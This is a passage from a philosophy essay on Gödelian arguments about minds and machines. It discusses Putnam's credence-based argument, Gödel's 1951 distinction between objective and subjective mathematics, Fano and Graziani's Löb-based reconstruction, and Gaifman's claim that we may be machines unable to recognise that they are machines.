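Suppose that her credences follow P, that acceptance means a credence above 0.5, and that P never accepts CL. Then her credences in R and D can add up to at most 1.5. If she is 99 per cent sure of D, she can be at most 51 per cent sure that P is correct. This is Putnam's conclusion in terms of credences, and it doesn't require her to be certain of anything. But if she is only 55 per cent sure of D, she can be 95 per cent sure that P is correct. She might then accept both claims without accepting CL, just as someone can accept that each of two lottery tickets will lose but be less sure that both will.

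So it matters how confident she should be of D. CL covers *any* evidence, including misleading evidence that nobody will ever have. Written in the symbols of arithmetic, CL is an enormously long formula that doesn't look like a sentence about beliefs. Suppose a student finds this formula in a respected textbook, presented as an established theorem. Experts have checked the proof, and nobody mentions P. People are ordinarily justified in accepting theorems on evidence like this. If P allows this too, then P accepts CL on the student's evidence, and CL is false.

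Someone else who has the text of P can run it on a description of the student's evidence and prove that CL is false. She can then reject CL while being as confident as she likes that P is correct. P then justifies a mathematical falsehood in some circumstances, but human standards do too, since mathematicians had good reasons for accepting Kempe's mistaken proof.

Putnam could object that he means ideal standards, and that an ideal student would work out what the formula says before trusting the textbook. If so, D is more plausible, but P no longer describes the standards by which people actually count as justified. People trust textbooks all the time without working out everything a theorem implies.

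He could also restrict the sentence to the evidence that a person has now, as in "P does not accept this sentence on my present evidence." She can't excuse a mistake about this sentence by pointing to strange evidence that somebody else might have. But like an inductor faced with a sentence about its credence today, she may have a credence so close to 0.5 that she can't tell whether it is above or below, while being almost sure that P describes her standards correctly. A credence slightly above 0.5 in a false sentence is a small error, and hardly a reason to reject P.

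Buechner's answer is not enough, because Putnam's argument doesn't require certainty about P. The argument does require standards of justification that people can be almost certain will not justify CL, whatever the evidence. Ordinary standards don't meet this requirement because they permit honest mistakes.

### A rule that nobody could recognise

Gödel's view in 1951 was less restrictive than Putnam's. He distinguished objective mathematics, which consists of all mathematical truths, from subjective mathematics, which consists of what people can prove. No finite rule can produce all of objective mathematics, but he allowed that one might produce all the axioms that people find evident. In a passage quoted in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011), he says that people could see that each of these axioms is true, one after another, but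 that the truth of all of them "could at most be known with empirical certainty". By this he meant certainty based on a sufficient number of instances or other inductive inferences.

The mind would then be equivalent, in pure mathematics, to a finite machine that cannot fully understand how it works. Gödel added that the mind would mistake this inability for its inexhaustibility. A mathematician who kept finding new axioms evident might think that no rule could describe her reasoning, even though her reasoning followed one.

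Fano and Graziani reconstruct the reasoning with Löb's theorem. They suppose that some Turing machine produces exactly the arithmetical sentences that people can prove, and that people can prove that it does. This leads to a contradiction, so either there is no such machine or we cannot know with mathematical certainty which one it is. They consider the result more anthropological than scientific. Someone might one day build a machine that simulates all intelligent human behaviour, but nobody would know with absolute certainty that it does so.

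They also mention an obstacle to empirical certainty. Mathematicians will only ever have proved a finite number of theorems, and infinitely many programs agree on any finite list but differ later. A scientist trying to identify the rule from the theorems would need another reason, such as simplicity, to prefer one program. This is a familiar difficulty with induction, and physicists have well-supported theories despite it.

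Haim Gaifman used Gödel's remark to diagnose the whole argument in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show* (2000). He calls a formal system recognisably valid if people can recognise that it faithfully represents their mathematical reasoning, or if it derives from such a system. Anyone who recognises this about a system T should accept Con(T) and can use it in her work, for instance by rejecting a hypothesis that she finds implies T is inconsistent. T cannot prove Con(T), so no recognisably valid system contains all of our mathematics.

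But there may be a system T* that contains all of it and that nobody could recognise as valid. In that case, Gaifman writes, we are "machines that are unable to recognize the fact that they are machines." This claim is stronger than Putnam's in 1960, which concerned only how complicated the machine might be. Even people with unlimited time and memory could not understand T* well enough to see that it is valid, because they could then use Gödel's construction to derive a contradiction.

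He imagines that somebody hands us a program with millions of instructions. It has proved every major theorem we know, and we have never found a mistake in its output. Most people would conclude that it is consistent, as they might if a superior being told them so. Gaifman says that such a belief does not come from mathematical reasoning, and therefore isn't a counterexample to the claim that the program can do all the mathematics people can. As with ZFC, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely it is that any mistake would have shown up by now.

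Gaifman also rejects the idea that people still have an advantage because they can believe in the program's consistency, while T* cannot prove it. A computer, like a person, can receive information from its surroundings, including testimony and its own record, and let this affect what it deduces. If a person and the program both believe that the program is consistent because of its record, their evidence is equally good.

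Gödel and Gaifman can allow this kind of belief because their rule covers only mathematics, and the evidence for the belief comes from outside mathematics. Putnam's P also includes the rules for weighing that evidence, so no evidence falls outside what P covers. *Reflexive reflections* can be read as an attempt to extend the argument to machines that learn from the world. Gaifman thought it unclear how far a suitable diagonal argument could do this, and thought the question went beyond Gödel's theorem.

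A machine with outside information has no fixed list of accepted sentences, because what it accepts depends on what happens to it. If the world supplies data that no program could generate, then perhaps no program could generate the list either, in which case Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to the list. Gaifman points out that a community whose members all follow algorithms amounts to one large program, so other mathematicians are not enough of an outside source. CL avoids this difficulty by covering every possible body of evidence, since the text of P determines what P would accept on each. But this coverage also means that a single student with a misleading textbook is enough to make CL false.
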